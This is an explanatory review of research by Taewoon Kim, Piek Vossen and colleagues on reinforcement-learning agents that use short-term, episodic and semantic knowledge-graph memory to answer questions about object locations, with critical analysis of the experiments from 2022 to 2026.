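# Piek Vossen, Taewoon Kim and colleagues on agents with short-term, episodic and semantic memory

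## Two kinds of long-term memory and the first experiment, with hand-written rules (2022)

In 2022 and 2023 five researchers in the Netherlands, Taewoon Kim, Michael Cochez, Vincent François-Lavet, Mark Neerincx and Piek Vossen, published two papers on artificial agents that store memories of particular events separately from general knowledge. An agent here is a program that observes an environment, acts in it and receives rewards. The distinction comes from psychology, where memory for events is called episodic memory and general knowledge is called semantic memory. The agents are small and work in a simple world where people put objects in places. An agent's task is to answer questions about where the objects are. The researchers tested whether an agent that can store only a limited number of facts answers better with both kinds of memory than with one.

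Kim is the first author of both papers. *Taewoon Kim*, a profile page at TU Delft, describes the agents as Kim's doctoral research at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam and names four supervisors: Cochez, François-Lavet and Frank van Harmelen of the VU, and Neerincx of TU Delft. Vossen is not among them. He is the last author of both papers, a position that often marks the senior researcher, but the four names after Kim's are in alphabetical order, so his position may only reflect that. His VU Amsterdam profile, *prof. dr. PTJM Vossen*, lists him as professor of computational lexicology, the study of words and their meanings by computer, and as coordinator of a separate project called "Make Robots Talk". The agents are joint work, but later versions went ahead without him. *HumemAI* (Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez, 2024) presents the continuing project under three names.

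All of this work received funding from the Hybrid Intelligence Center, a ten-year Dutch programme. Van Harmelen leads it, according to the University of Twente's *Hybrid Intelligence* page, and Vossen is one of its principal investigators. TU Delft's *kick off hybrid intelligence project* puts the budget at 20 million euros across six universities and describes the aim as expanding human intellect instead of replacing it. That aim helps explain why the first paper, which is otherwise about memory, also tests agents working together.

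### What psychologists mean by the two memories

The pair of terms goes back to a 1972 chapter by the psychologist Endel Tulving. In a 1987 note on the chapter, Tulving described episodic memory as memory for personal events and their relations in time and space, and semantic memory as a person's organised knowledge of words and other symbols, what they refer to, and the rules for using them. He added that the distinction was "not at all original", since philosophers and people who studied memory disorders had expressed similar ideas before him.

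Kim, Cochez and colleagues (2022), in *A Machine With Human-Like Memory Systems*, explain the difference between semantic and episodic memory with two questions about laptops. Most people can use semantic memory to answer that laptops in general are "on desks", without knowing when or where they learned it. To say where Karen's laptop is, they need episodic memory, because they have to recall an occasion on which they saw it.

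How much of this a program can copy depends on which of Tulving's definitions one uses. His early definition is based on a memory's content, which is easy to write down. Three decades later, in *Episodic Memory*, Tulving (2002) described the essence of episodic memory as a combination of self, a felt sense of time and autonoetic awareness, the awareness of re-experiencing one's own past. He also held that people and other animals can use knowledge of past experiences without re-experiencing them, and described scrub jays, birds that hide food, as having an "episodic-like" memory. By this later definition, a stored fact with a time attached is at best episodic-like. Kim and colleagues cite Tulving's work from the 1970s and 1980s, and they build a record of what, where and when.

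It is also not settled whether the brain keeps two separate stores. The best evidence that it does comes from patients. Early Alzheimer's disease typically damages memory for events while general knowledge holds up, and semantic dementia does roughly the reverse. Brain scans of healthy people give weaker support. Tibon, Greve and colleagues (2026), in *Neural activations and representations during episodic versus semantic memory retrieval*, had 40 people recall which brand name went with a logo, either from real-world knowledge or from an invented pairing they had studied beforehand. They expected successful recall of the two kinds to engage different brain networks, but in the networks they had picked in advance, the data were about 13 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. This matters little for the agents, because the case for two stores in a program rests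 on whether they help it answer questions. "Human-like" in the agent paper's title refers to the inspiration for the design, and the experiments do not test whether the agents' memory resembles human memory.

Tulving regarded the two memories as interdependent from 1972 onward, as Renoult and Rugg (2020) point out in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*. This part of his view fits some of the agents well. They turn repeated events into general knowledge and use general knowledge when they have no record of an event, as the rules below show.

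### From an observation to a stored fact

Each memory store is a small knowledge graph made up of triples, which link two things by a named relation, as in (laptop, AtLocation, desk). Kim and colleagues chose this format because both people and programs can read and write it, and because it let them use ConceptNet, a large public graph of commonsense knowledge that includes where everyday objects are usually found. *HumemAI* gives the further reason that an external graph is easier to correct. Language models store most of their knowledge in their network weights, where it is hard to correct one outdated fact without losing others, whereas a program can change a single line in a graph. A program can also infer new facts from the graph. For example, if the bathroom is north of the kitchen, and south is the inverse of north, then the kitchen is south of the bathroom.

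The agents need slightly more than triples. Suppose that at step 42 the agent sees James put his laptop on his desk. The observation arrives as a quadruple, a fact of four parts:

(James's laptop, AtLocation, James's desk, 42)

The agent can store an observation unchanged as an episodic memory, with its owner and time. To store it as a semantic memory, the agent removes the owner and replaces the time with a strength, which counts how often it has seen laptops on desks. (laptop, AtLocation, desk, 10) is therefore a stronger memory than (laptop, AtLocation, garage, 5).

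Either version takes up one slot, and memory capacity, the total number of slots, is fixed, so a slot used for one can't be used for the other. The agent can use the episodic fact only to say where James's laptop is, and that answer is exact until he moves it. It can use the semantic fact to answer for anyone who owns a laptop, including people whose laptop it has never seen, but it will be right only as often as people keep their laptops in the usual place.

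Programs with both kinds of memory already existed. Kim and colleagues name ACT-R and Soar, two long-running computer models of the whole human mind, and fault them for a lack of computational experiments. That criticism is too sweeping, because the team's own follow-up, *A Machine with Short-Term, Episodic, and Semantic Memory Systems* (Kim, Cochez and colleagues, 2023), cites a 2011 study in which Gorski and Laird used Soar to learn how to retrieve episodic memories. Episodic Memory Reader, a 2019 system, had a more similar task, since it learned what to keep in order to answer questions later. But it had a single memory store, made of lists of numbers that a person cannot easily interpret.

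### The Room and its four sets of rules

The team built a simulated environment, the Room, to compare the two uses of memory. It follows the format of OpenAI Gym, a standard interface for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The 2022 agents did not learn this way, but the environment already supported agents that would.

Ten people share one large room. Each has one object at a time, from ten possible kinds, and puts it somewhere. At every step the agent sees one person's object and its place, and receives one question, for example (Karen's cat, AtLocation). A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A run lasts 1,000 steps, so the highest possible score is 1,000. The agent never sees the whole room at once (partial observability), so it can answer most questions only from memory.

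The room changes at random. With probability 0.7, a person puts an object in its usual place according to ConceptNet, which the team reduced to one usual place per kind of object. Otherwise the object goes in a random place, so a laptop can end up in a tree. People move their object with probability 0.1 and exchange it for another kind with probability 0.1. The agent stays still, but two people swap positions with probability 0.5 to imitate an agent walking around. Kim and colleagues say they tuned these values to resemble a realistic environment.

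They then wrote four policies by hand. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do, in this case what to delete and which memory to answer from.

| Agent | Memory at the start | What it deletes when a store is full | What it answers from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic only | Empty | The oldest event | The latest relevant event |
| Semantic only | Empty | The weakest fact | The strongest relevant fact |
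| Both, from scratch | Empty, with half the slots for each store | Similar events that one semantic fact can replace; in the semantic store, the weakest fact | The latest relevant event or, failing that, the strongest relevant fact |
| Both, prefilled | Usual places from ConceptNet, with the spare slots given to events | The oldest event | The latest relevant event or, failing that, the strongest relevant fact |

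All four agents had the same total capacity in each comparison. The from-scratch agent split its slots evenly between episodic and semantic memory because, according to the authors, it had no advance information about which mattered more. The prefilled agent needed only ten slots for facts, one for the usual place of each of the ten kinds of object, so with a total of 32 slots it could keep 22 for events.

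People seem to have something like the fallback rule. In *A Toaster in the Bathroom* (Zoellner, Heinen and colleagues, 2025), 60 men explored a virtual home in which some objects were in the wrong room, and were asked a day later where things had been. When they misplaced an out-of-place object that had played no part in their task, they tended to put it in the room where it normally belongs. They didn't show this tendency with objects that had mattered to the task. The resemblance is loose, because general knowledge seems to influence people's recollection itself, while the agents check semantic memory only after finding nothing in episodic memory.

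That strict order of precedence has a cost, and the settings allow a rough estimate of it. Suppose that each person moves their object with probability 0.1 at every step, choosing the usual place 70 percent of the time. If the object is still one the person holds, a memory that is *k* steps old is then right with a probability of about

0.9^*k* + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9^*k*)

The first term covers the case in which nobody has moved the object. The second covers objects that have moved but are in the remembered place anyway. This is true of about half the moved objects, mostly because both placements were the usual one. When a memory is nine steps old, the sum drops below 0.7, the success rate of an agent that just names the usual place. With ten people and one observation per step, memories that old must have been common. A better rule would stop using an event once it was too old, but neither of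 the agents with two stores had such a rule.

### What happened

The hand-written rules beat agents that deleted or answered at random, and agents that did both at random came last. The ranking of the four policies depended on memory capacity. With few slots, the episodic-only agent scored highest. Kim and colleagues explain that such a small memory cannot hold enough to learn how the world generally works. Indeed, an agent with fewer than ten slots cannot keep even one fact per kind of object. As capacity grew, the agents with semantic memory improved, and the prefilled one did especially well. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a result of its already having general knowledge, so it could focus on events.

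The paper's conclusion that an agent with both memories outperforms an agent with one therefore holds only when there is enough memory to divide between the two. The ranking at small capacities also depends on the setup. In the 2023 version of the Room, with more people and different odds, the semantic-only agent beat the episodic-only one.

The prefilled agent's lead also needs a caveat. The agent had the same number of memory slots as its rivals but much more information, because its stored facts came from the same ConceptNet entries that the simulation used to place 70 percent of the objects. The design therefore guaranteed that the agent's general knowledge would fit the room, and the experiment didn't test this.

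It is hard to tell how large these differences were, because the 2022 paper gives its scores in charts, from a single run of an environment full of random events, with no measure of how much scores would vary between runs. An archived leaderboard entry for Kim and colleagues lists a reward of 700 for a hand-written agent with 32 slots, but doesn't name the policy. If that figure is right, it is less impressive than it looks, because an agent that ignored the ten people and always named the usual place would also be expected to score about 700 out of 1,000. This assumes that "desk" counts as a correct answer for "James's desk", as the semantic policies require.

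The experiment on collaboration used the same rules with two agents, which pooled their memories to answer questions. If one had last seen Karen's cat in her office at step 21 and the other had seen it on her desk at step 22, they would answer with the later sighting. Two agents with 16 slots each answered more questions correctly than one agent with 32. The researchers attribute this to the pair covering more of the room by exploring it in different directions. That is plausible, but two agents that each see one person per step also observe twice as much as one agent does. The comparison kept only total storage equal, so the result reflects the extra observation at least as much as the shared memory. No human took part, although the paper presents the Room as a setting for people and machines to work together. HHAI 2022 Workshop's *Accepted Papers* (2022) lists the paper for a meeting on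 that theme, held in Amsterdam in June 2022.

The larger limit is that the agents did not learn their policies. The paper's abstract describes an environment in which an agent "has to properly learn" how to store and retrieve memories, but in these runs the rewards were used only to measure performance. The agents did learn in one sense, because strengths in the semantic store rose as they saw more laptops on desks, but the rules for deleting and answering were the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. The experiment therefore compared four sets of rules, and its results don't show how much of each score came from the type of memory used. This is clearest for the episodic-only agent. With no record of James's laptop but several records of other people's laptops on desks, it could in principle have guessed "desk". Its rule did not provide for that, and a better rule might have narrowed the gap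 that the authors attribute to semantic memory.

Kim and colleagues left open whether agents trained by reinforcement learning could do as well as those with hand-written rules. In 2023 they took up part of that question with an agent that learned whether to keep each new observation and where to store it, but still used a fixed rule for answering.

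## The AAAI 2023 agent that learns what to store and what to forget

Kim and colleagues presented the learning agent in Washington in February 2023, at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It works in a larger version of the Room and has an extra short-term memory with a single slot. Every observation goes there first, and the agent must then forget it or move it to episodic or semantic memory.

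The agent learns only this storage choice. The researchers programmed everything else with rules much like those of 2022, which determine what to delete from a full store, how to turn "Bob's laptop" into "laptop", and which memory to answer from. They had the agent learn the storage choice because psychologists hold that short-term memories either move into long-term memory or are forgotten, but have "no clear explanation on how this choice is made".

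### One question about Bob's laptop

Kim and colleagues illustrate their rules with Bob's laptop. Suppose that the agent sees it on the desk at step 42 and in the cupboard at step 43. The short-term store now holds

(Bob's laptop, AtLocation, cupboard, 43)

If the agent forgets this fact, it is deleted. If the agent moves it to episodic memory, it stays unchanged, and a full store drops its oldest event to make room. If the agent moves it to semantic memory, the program removes Bob's name and the time and adds 1 to the strength of (laptop, AtLocation, cupboard). If that fact is new and the store is full, the store drops its weakest fact.

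At step 44 the agent receives the question (Bob's laptop, AtLocation, ?). The program searches episodic memory first. If both sightings are there, it uses the later one and correctly answers "cupboard". If only the sighting from step 42 is there, it answers "desk". If there is no event about Bob's laptop, it searches semantic memory, where it might find the cupboard with a strength of 2 and the desk with a strength of 3. It uses the stronger fact and again answers "desk". If neither store holds anything relevant, the search returns nothing. In this example the agent answers correctly only if it kept the latest sighting as an event.

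Strength is the number of times the agent has chosen to store a fact in semantic memory, whereas in 2022 every sighting counted. A well-trained agent can therefore leave unusual locations out of the count.

The retrieval rule can also lead an agent to present a guess as a memory, a weakness that the scores don't show. Kim and colleagues motivate their work with a robot that reminds nursing home residents to take their pills. If the robot no longer has a record of where the pills are, it can use general knowledge and say "You left your pills in the cabinet". The Room gives the same reward for a lucky guess as for a remembered fact, so the reward doesn't train an agent to distinguish them.

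### How the agent learns to choose

The agent uses deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how much reward will follow from each possible action. The network's input is the content of all three stores. Every person, object and place has its own embedding, a list of 32 numbers that training adjusts. To represent a fact, the program joins the lists for its parts. For "Bob's laptop" it adds Bob's list to the laptop's, so the network can learn individuals' habits. The program sorts events by time and general facts by strength but leaves out the times and strengths themselves, so the network receives their order but not the size of the differences.

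Each store has its own LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence item by item and keeps a running summary. Further layers combine the three summaries to estimate the values of forgetting the observation, storing it as an event and storing it as general knowledge. Once trained, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. The network is small, with about 265,000 parameters, and an agent with 32 long-term slots took about three hours to train on one ordinary processor.

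During training, the program compares the network's estimate for an action with a target:

target = *r* + 0.65 × max Q(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the reward for the question just answered, 1 or 0, and *s*′ is the state of the stores at the next step. Max Q(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action available then. An older copy of the network, replaced every ten steps, supplies that estimate. Training adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the targets. The agent chooses at random at first and relies increasingly on its estimates over 16 training episodes, each a complete run of the environment.

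The discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, is low at 0.65. A correct answer five steps later counts for about 12 percent as much as an immediate one, and one ten steps later for little more than 1 percent, although the agent may keep a fact for dozens of steps. Kim and colleagues tried several values and found that 0.65 worked best, but they did not explain why. A likely reason is that a stored fact is about as useful for the next question as for a much later one, so the agent can learn the fact's value from the next few questions.

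### Scores at six memory sizes

The 2023 Room has 64 people, 16 kinds of object and 28 places. People now move their objects according to fixed personal routines rather than at random. On average, an object is in its usual place according to ConceptNet in half of the placements. At each step, the agent observes one person, in a fixed order, and answers one question about something it has already seen. A run lasts 128 steps, so the agent sees everyone twice and can score at most 128.

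Kim and colleagues trained one agent that starts each run with an empty semantic memory and another that starts with the usual places from ConceptNet already stored. Both split their long-term slots equally between events and general facts. The three baselines do not learn. One stores every observation as an event, another stores every observation as general knowledge, and the third has both stores and picks among the three actions at random. The researchers repeated each experiment five times and tested each resulting agent in ten runs. The table gives the average scores and standard deviations.

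| Long-term slots | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic only | 17.4 ± 1.0 | 23.6 ± 2.7 | 35.0 ± 2.3 | 56.8 ± 4.1 | 90.6 ± 5.0 | 128.0 ± 0.0 |
| Semantic only | 22.4 ± 4.5 | 36.8 ± 3.0 | 61.6 ± 4.6 | 84.2 ± 3.3 | 91.6 ± 4.4 | 92.2 ± 1.6 |
| Both, random choice | 15.4 ± 2.6 | 25.0 ± 3.0 | 39.4 ± 3.8 | 54.6 ± 4.5 | 76.0 ± 12.5 | 82.6 ± 9.1 |
| Both, learned, empty start | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 37.6 ± 1.2 | 60.4 ± 3.1 | 85.3 ± 3.9 | 109.1 ± 4.0 | 117.9 ± 4.6 |
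| Both, learned, prefilled | 25.5 ± 0.6 | 38.2 ± 2.5 | 59.2 ± 4.0 | 86.8 ± 2.3 | 116.5 ± 0.9 | 123.8 ± 1.2 |

Kim and colleagues conclude in the abstract that an agent with human-like memory "can outperform" one without it. The results with 32 slots support this. The learned agent with the empty start answered about 17 more questions correctly than the better of the two single-store agents, a gap several times the variation between runs. But in the closing section they drop the "can" and write that the experiment confirms that machines with this memory structure outperform those without it. The table doesn't support that. With 64 slots, the episodic-only agent answered every question correctly, and both learned agents fell short. With 16 slots or fewer, the learned agents and the semantic-only agent scored about the same, and at 8 the semantic-only agent was slightly ahead, though by less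 than the variation between runs.

A rough count, which is not in the paper, accounts for most of this pattern. With 64 people and 16 kinds of object, each kind has about four owners at a time, and about two of them keep it in the usual place. One general fact therefore gives the right answer for about two people, and one event for only one. With 32 slots, an agent that stores only events covers 32 people. An agent that uses 16 of those slots for general facts covers about 32 people with the facts and can cover another 16 with events, for a total of about 48. With 64 slots, storing one event per person covers everyone, so general facts add no further coverage.

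If the questions are spread evenly over the people seen so far, an episodic-only agent with 32 event slots answers every question correctly until it has seen more than 32 people, and then its share of correct answers falls to half. That would give about 86 correct answers over a whole run, and Kim and colleagues measured 90.6. The perfect score with 64 slots shows that objects were always still where the agent had last seen them when the questions came. In the 2022 Room, events went out of date within a few steps, but here an agent loses an event only by deleting it.

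The same count may explain why the ranking at small capacities reversed between the two papers. In the 2022 experiment by Kim and colleagues, ten people shared ten kinds of object, so each kind had about one owner, who used the usual place 70 percent of the time. A general fact therefore covered less than one person on average, and it was better to use a slot for a recent event. Whether general knowledge helps when memory is small thus depends on how many individuals it covers.

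At small capacities, the learned agents did as well as the semantic-only agent even though they had to reserve half their slots for events. The count does not explain this. The semantic-only agent probably lost space to clutter, because it has to store every observation as general knowledge, including oddities such as trains in kitchens, which the learned agents can leave out.

The equal split probably lowered the learned agents' scores at 64 slots. They had 32 slots for general facts in a world with only 16 kinds of object, and they could not use the spare ones for events. A more flexible split might have brought their scores closer to 128, but they could not have beaten an agent that already had a perfect score.

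The benefit of having two stores came from putting the right facts in the right store. At 32 slots the random agent, which also had both stores, scored 76.0, well below either single-store agent. The paper does not compare the trained agent with a sensible hand-written rule for choosing the store, so the 2022 question of whether trained agents can match hand-written ones stayed open.

### What the trained agents store

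To find out what the agents had learned, Kim and colleagues looked at the values the network gave to the three actions during test runs. When an observation was unusual, such as Frank's train being at the circus, both agents gave the highest value to storing it as an event. This is the sensible choice, because knowing where Frank's train is doesn't help to locate anyone else's.

The agents handled ordinary observations differently. When the agent that started with an empty semantic memory saw Ann's bowl in the cupboard, it stored the fact in semantic memory. The prefilled agent forgot such observations, and its semantic memory never changed. Its stored facts already covered the ordinary cases, so it could use all its event slots for exceptions. The empty-start agent made some mistakes, such as treating the kitchen as the usual place for a train, when in this world it is the zoo. Kim and colleagues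 attribute its lower scores to such errors.

The example of Ann's bowl comes from step 2 of a run, when the agent's long-term memory was almost empty and nothing in its stores could have shown that bowls usually go in cupboards. The agent must have relied on what its network had learned in earlier training episodes. "Empty start" therefore describes only the knowledge graph. Some of the agent's general knowledge was in the network's weights, where people can't read or correct it, although readability was one of the reasons for using a graph. This also limits what the agent could do elsewhere, because a kind of object that never came up in training would have no trained embedding. The paper includes no test with new objects.

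The prefilled agent forgets any observation that matches a stored fact and keeps everything else as an event. A hand-written program with that rule would probably have scored about as well. But the agent learned this strategy from rewards alone, without anyone telling it which observations were ordinary. That is a real result, though a modest one, since its world has only three actions and one kind of relation.

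### A world that suits two memories

The Room contains both habits that most people share and exceptions that belong to one person, which are the two things the agent's memory can represent. Kim and colleagues set the share of usual placements at one half to avoid favouring either episodic or semantic memory, but this also favours having both. If everyone always used the usual place, an agent wouldn't need to remember events, and if people chose places at random, general facts would be nearly useless. The experiment covers only the setting in between, so it doesn't show how quickly the advantage of having both memories shrinks towards either extreme.

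The researchers tell users on the software's PyPI download page, *The Room environment*, that the best strategy is to have both memories. The packaged environment also applies the deletion and answering rules itself, so the user's agent only chooses among the three actions. Anyone who tests a different agent on it therefore starts with the team's division of memory, which makes the environment a good test of how well an agent manages two stores, but not of whether it should have them.

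The objection applies most to the prefilled agent, whose general facts fit the room by design, as they did in 2022. Kim and colleagues call these facts "perfect world knowledge" and credit them for the higher scores. Real general knowledge is less reliable. In a household that keeps its bowls in a drawer, an agent that had learned the same behavior would keep the general fact that bowls are in the cupboard, because it never updates its general facts. It could still store the location of each bowl separately, but each would take up an event slot.

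The empty-start agent's lead at 32 slots is more convincing because the agent received no facts in advance. It had to learn during training which observations were ordinary, as any agent would in a world with regular habits. Assuming such a world is plausible, since homes and offices have regular habits, with exceptions. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to exploit this regularity when it exists and memory is neither very scarce nor plentiful.

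### What was new beside Soar and ACT-R

In 2023 Kim and colleagues again criticized ACT-R and Soar, this time for lacking methods such as reinforcement learning. But in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), Laird describes reinforcement learning in both, where it adjusts which rule or operator the program tends to select. Soar also has separate episodic and semantic memories, while ACT-R has a single store for facts.

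The criticism is stronger if it concerns storage. According to Laird, ACT-R adds an item to long-term memory whenever it clears one of its short-term buffers, and Soar records every change in its working memory as part of an episode. Only Soar's semantic memory needs an explicit instruction to store something. Neither program deletes facts or episodes from long-term memory, although facts unused for long enough may become impossible to retrieve. The 2023 agent learns to choose what to keep in a few slots, a choice that ACT-R and Soar rarely have to make.

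Han, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Episodic Memory Reader*, had already trained a network to choose what to forget. It read a long document or video piece by piece and, whenever its memory was full, picked an entry to delete without knowing which question would come later. It beat fixed deletion rules on questions about both text and video, which are far richer material than the Room's. Their system stores every new piece and learns what to delete, whereas the 2023 agent learns what to store and deletes by a fixed rule. The new element in 2023 was the choice between storing a dated record of one person's object and storing an undated fact about that kind of object.

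The most similar agent built in Soar learned when and how to retrieve memories, rather than what to store. In *Learning to use episodic memory*, Gorski and Laird (2011) put the agent in a world with a shelter and two wells, only one of which has water at any time. Each time the agent drinks, the water moves to the other well. Since the agent sees only the place where it is, it has to recall where it last drank. Soar stored every episode automatically, and the agent learned by trial and error when to search its memory and what to search for. In a harder version, it had to recall an earlier situation and then step forward to what happened next, and it found the best strategy in 71 percent of trials. In *Integrating Declarative Long-Term Memory Retrievals into Reinforcement Learning*, Li later applied learned retrieval to a semantic memory holding all of DBpedia, a public knowledge graph with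 millions of entries. Li noted that most agents of this type still used hand-written rules for using their memory.

Gorski and Laird also tried to have an agent learn what to store, but failed. They replaced the agent's episodic memory with a single bit, enough to record which well it had last used. The agent reached the best possible behaviour within 500 actions when they supplied the rule for setting the bit, but it never found a good strategy when it had to learn even part of that rule. They explain that if the agent sets the bit at the wrong moment, it has nothing else in memory to help it recover.

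The 2023 agent learned what to store, probably because Kim and colleagues had removed most of what made the task hard. Their fixed retrieval rule determines from the start how every stored fact will be used, whereas the agent in the world of wells had to work out what its bit meant while also learning how to act on it. The Room also gives feedback after every step, and because the agent observes people in a fixed order, a bad choice never changes what it sees next. If the agent decided how to move through rooms, a bad choice could affect its later observations.

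## Later agents that explore many rooms (2024 to 2026)

Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez later built agents that decide how to move through rooms. Vossen and Neerincx did not take part. Kim now works under the name HumemAI, which appears on Kim's papers as an affiliation in Amsterdam. In 2024 it was the name of the agent and its software. In their 2024 overview of the project, Kim and colleagues hoped to move on to text, images and questions in ordinary language, but their 2026 experiments still use simulated rooms and questions about where things are.

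### Two memories in a maze

In August 2024 the three researchers put an agent in a maze of connected rooms. They later rewrote the paper as *Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory in a Partially Observable Environment* (Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez, 2026), but the 2024 version describes a different agent and experiment. A run lasts 100 steps with ten questions at each step, so the maximum score is 1,000. No agent could reach it, because none can keep track of the whole maze at once.

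The agent learns in two phases. In the first, it moves by a fixed rule and learns what to store and in which memory. In the second, it keeps what it learned about storage and learns where to walk. It still answers the questions using a hand-written rule.

Kim and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the two memories, and a baseline agent that keeps a history of its observations instead of a knowledge graph. To make the comparison fair, they gave the baseline as many training episodes as the two phases combined, and a network twice as large as the one trained in each phase. The table gives average scores and standard deviations over five runs, after both phases.

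| Agent | 12 slots | 24 slots | 48 slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both memories | 160 ± 30 | 214 ± 64 | 235 ± 37 |
| Episodic only | 194 ± 29 | 209 ± 30 | 225 ± 25 |
| Semantic only | 124 ± 65 | 112 ± 79 | 226 ± 97 |
| Observation history | 144 ± 14 | 138 ± 52 | 200 ± 15 |

The authors say their results show superior performance, especially for agents with both memories, but the scores don't support singling out those agents. With 12 slots, the episodic-only agent did better. With 24 and 48 slots, the agent with both memories led by 5 and 10 points, far less than the variation between runs.

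The scores after the first phase further weaken the case for two memories. While the agents moved by the fixed rule, the agent with both memories scored 105, 127 and 118 at the three capacities, against 191, 227 and 201 for the episodic-only agent. Learning to explore let the agent with both memories catch up, while the episodic-only agent's scores stayed about the same.

The evidence that the knowledge graph helps is stronger. The agent with two memories and the episodic-only agent both scored higher on average than the history baseline at every capacity, although the two-memory agent's lead was small at 12 slots. A longer history did not help the baseline, which scored 155 ± 77 with 96 slots and 144 ± 68 with 192. Kim and colleagues suggest that long histories contain irrelevant information or confuse the learning process. But the semantic-only agent did worse than the baseline at 12 and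 24 slots, so a graph alone was not enough to beat the baseline at every capacity.

They also found that during a run with 48 slots, the network shifted weight from episodic to semantic memory, which they interpret as growing reliance on general knowledge. But an agent can use a memory without needing it. With 48 slots, the agents with only one of the two memories scored 225 and 226, close to the 235 of the agent with both.

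### One graph instead of two stores

In February 2026 the rewritten paper replaced the 2024 text on the preprint server, so readers who follow an older citation now find the new experiment. Its agent no longer has separate episodic and semantic memories. It still has a short-term store for the current observation, but it keeps everything else in one graph. Each fact in the graph is labelled with when the agent added it, when it last used it, and how many times it has recalled it.

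An example from *Neuro-Symbolic Meta-Policies for Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory under Partial Observability* (Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez, 2026) shows how the agent uses the labels. Suppose that at step 12 its memory holds three facts:

| Fact | Added | Last used | Times recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah is in the living room | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| Sarah is in the kitchen | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| The floor lamp is in the attic | 2 | 9 | 3 |

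The agent does not resolve the contradiction about Sarah when it stores the facts. When asked where she is, a rule that picks the newest fact gives "kitchen", while rules that pick the most recently used or most often used fact give "living room". If Sarah has just moved, only "kitchen" is right. The labels also determine what the agent deletes when its memory is full. A rule that removes the fact recalled least often deletes Sarah's latest position, while rules that remove the oldest fact or the one that has gone unused the longest delete the lamp's position.

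The agent uses the same kind of ranking to explore. When it has conflicting facts about what lies north of a room, it uses their labels to choose one. It then builds a map and takes the shortest path to the room it has visited least. Three rules each for answering, exploring and deleting give 27 possible combinations.

This memory is closer to episodic than to semantic memory, as the earlier papers use those terms. The earlier agents could merge repeated sightings into one general fact, but the new agent stores each sighting separately, even of the same table in the same room. It makes 500 to 600 observations in a run, and roughly 300 of them are distinct facts, so many of its slots hold repeats.

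The new world also has little to generalize about. It has one sofa, one desk and one David, so a fact about sofas in general would be no more useful than a fact about that sofa. The researchers did not compare the new memory with the old division into two stores, so the change is not evidence that the division was a mistake. But after the 2024 scores, there was little evidence that the division helped in a world of many rooms.

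### Programmed search against trained networks

The new environment, later named RoomKG, has 49 rooms in a seven-by-seven grid. It contains 18 objects that stay in place, mostly furniture, and 18 that move, which have people's names. Thirty-six inner walls open and close on fixed schedules. The agent sees only its current room. At each of 100 steps it answers one question and then moves or stays, so the highest possible score is 100. Apart from the agent's own behavior, everything happens the same way in every run. The test differs from the training environment only in the order of the questions.

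The most reliable scores come from a revised manuscript on the same experiment, *A Neurosymbolic Benchmark for Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory in Partially Observable Environments* (Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez, 2026). With 512 memory slots, enough for nearly everything it observes, the agent with the labelled graph answered 45.6 questions correctly in the test, while the best neural agent at any capacity answered 14.2. The 45.6 is for the combination of rules that did best in training, although another combination reached 46.5 in the test. The neural agents process a list of recent observations with an LSTM or a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Kim and colleagues described the graph agent's lead as roughly fourfold in February and as more than threefold in the revision.

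This comparison is uneven. The graph agent does not learn, because the researchers programmed how it searches for new rooms and looks up answers. The neural agents had 200 training episodes to learn answering and moving together, as a single choice among 245 combinations of 49 rooms and five moves. The LSTM agent stopped reaching new rooms after about 30 steps and the Transformer agent after about 50, while the graph agent had visited all 49 rooms by step 70. Memory cannot help an agent locate things in rooms it never entered, so the gap in scores reflects exploration as well as memory.

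An anonymous reviewer for the journal *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* raised this objection to an earlier version, calling the comparison "substantially confounded" and recommending major revisions. The reviewer also pointed out that the neural agents, unlike the graph agent, received no explicit times. In response, Kim and colleagues trained new neural agents that received the time of each observation, but these did no better. Missing time information is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the graph agent still has the advantage of its programmed search and lookup. In their cover letter, they thanked the three reviewers for finding "real errors". The journal lists the revised manuscript as a new submission.

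The revised manuscript also includes a graph agent without labels, which picks at random when its facts conflict. With 512 slots, it answered 42.1 questions correctly, only 3.5 fewer than the agent with labels. Most of the lead over the neural agents therefore does not depend on the labels. The labels may not explain all of the 3.5-question difference either, since the agent without labels heads for the nearest unvisited room, while the agent with labels heads for the least visited one. Kim and colleagues nevertheless conclude that "annotations, not a bigger store, are what make the difference". This fairly describes the small gap between the two graph agents, because the one without labels stores no repeats and so holds more distinct facts. The effect is probably small because half of the objects never move, so the agent needs to find them only once and the age of the memory doesn't matter.

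With 16 slots or fewer, the neural agents did better than the graph agents. The authors attribute this to guessing shaped by rewards. This is plausible, because training and testing take place in the same building, with the furniture in the same rooms in every run. A network can therefore learn during training where the sofa is and answer without having seen it in the current run. A test in a building with a new layout would show how much of the neural agents' score depends on such knowledge, and whether the agents in the next two papers learned anything they could use elsewhere.

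### Learning to keep or drop each fact

An agent with 512 memory slots hardly needs to choose what to remember. In *Short-Term-to-Long-Term Memory Transfer for Knowledge Graphs under Partial Observability* (2026), Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez reduced the capacity to 128 and trained an agent to choose. Unlike the 2023 agent, this one has a single long-term memory, so it only decides whether to keep or drop each fact. The paper, posted in May, appeared in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* for the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Montréal in August 2026.

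The agent makes several of these decisions at every step because it observes five or six facts in each room: its own position, what lies in each of the four directions, and the location of any object there. If it made the decisions for all *n* facts jointly, it would have 2^*n* possible actions, which is only 32 or 64 here but about a million with 20 facts. The number of actions would also change from step to step, and standard deep Q-learning needs a fixed set.

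The researchers therefore had one network estimate two values for each fact, one for keeping it and one for dropping it, so *n* facts require 2*n* estimates. For each fact, the agent takes the action with the higher value.

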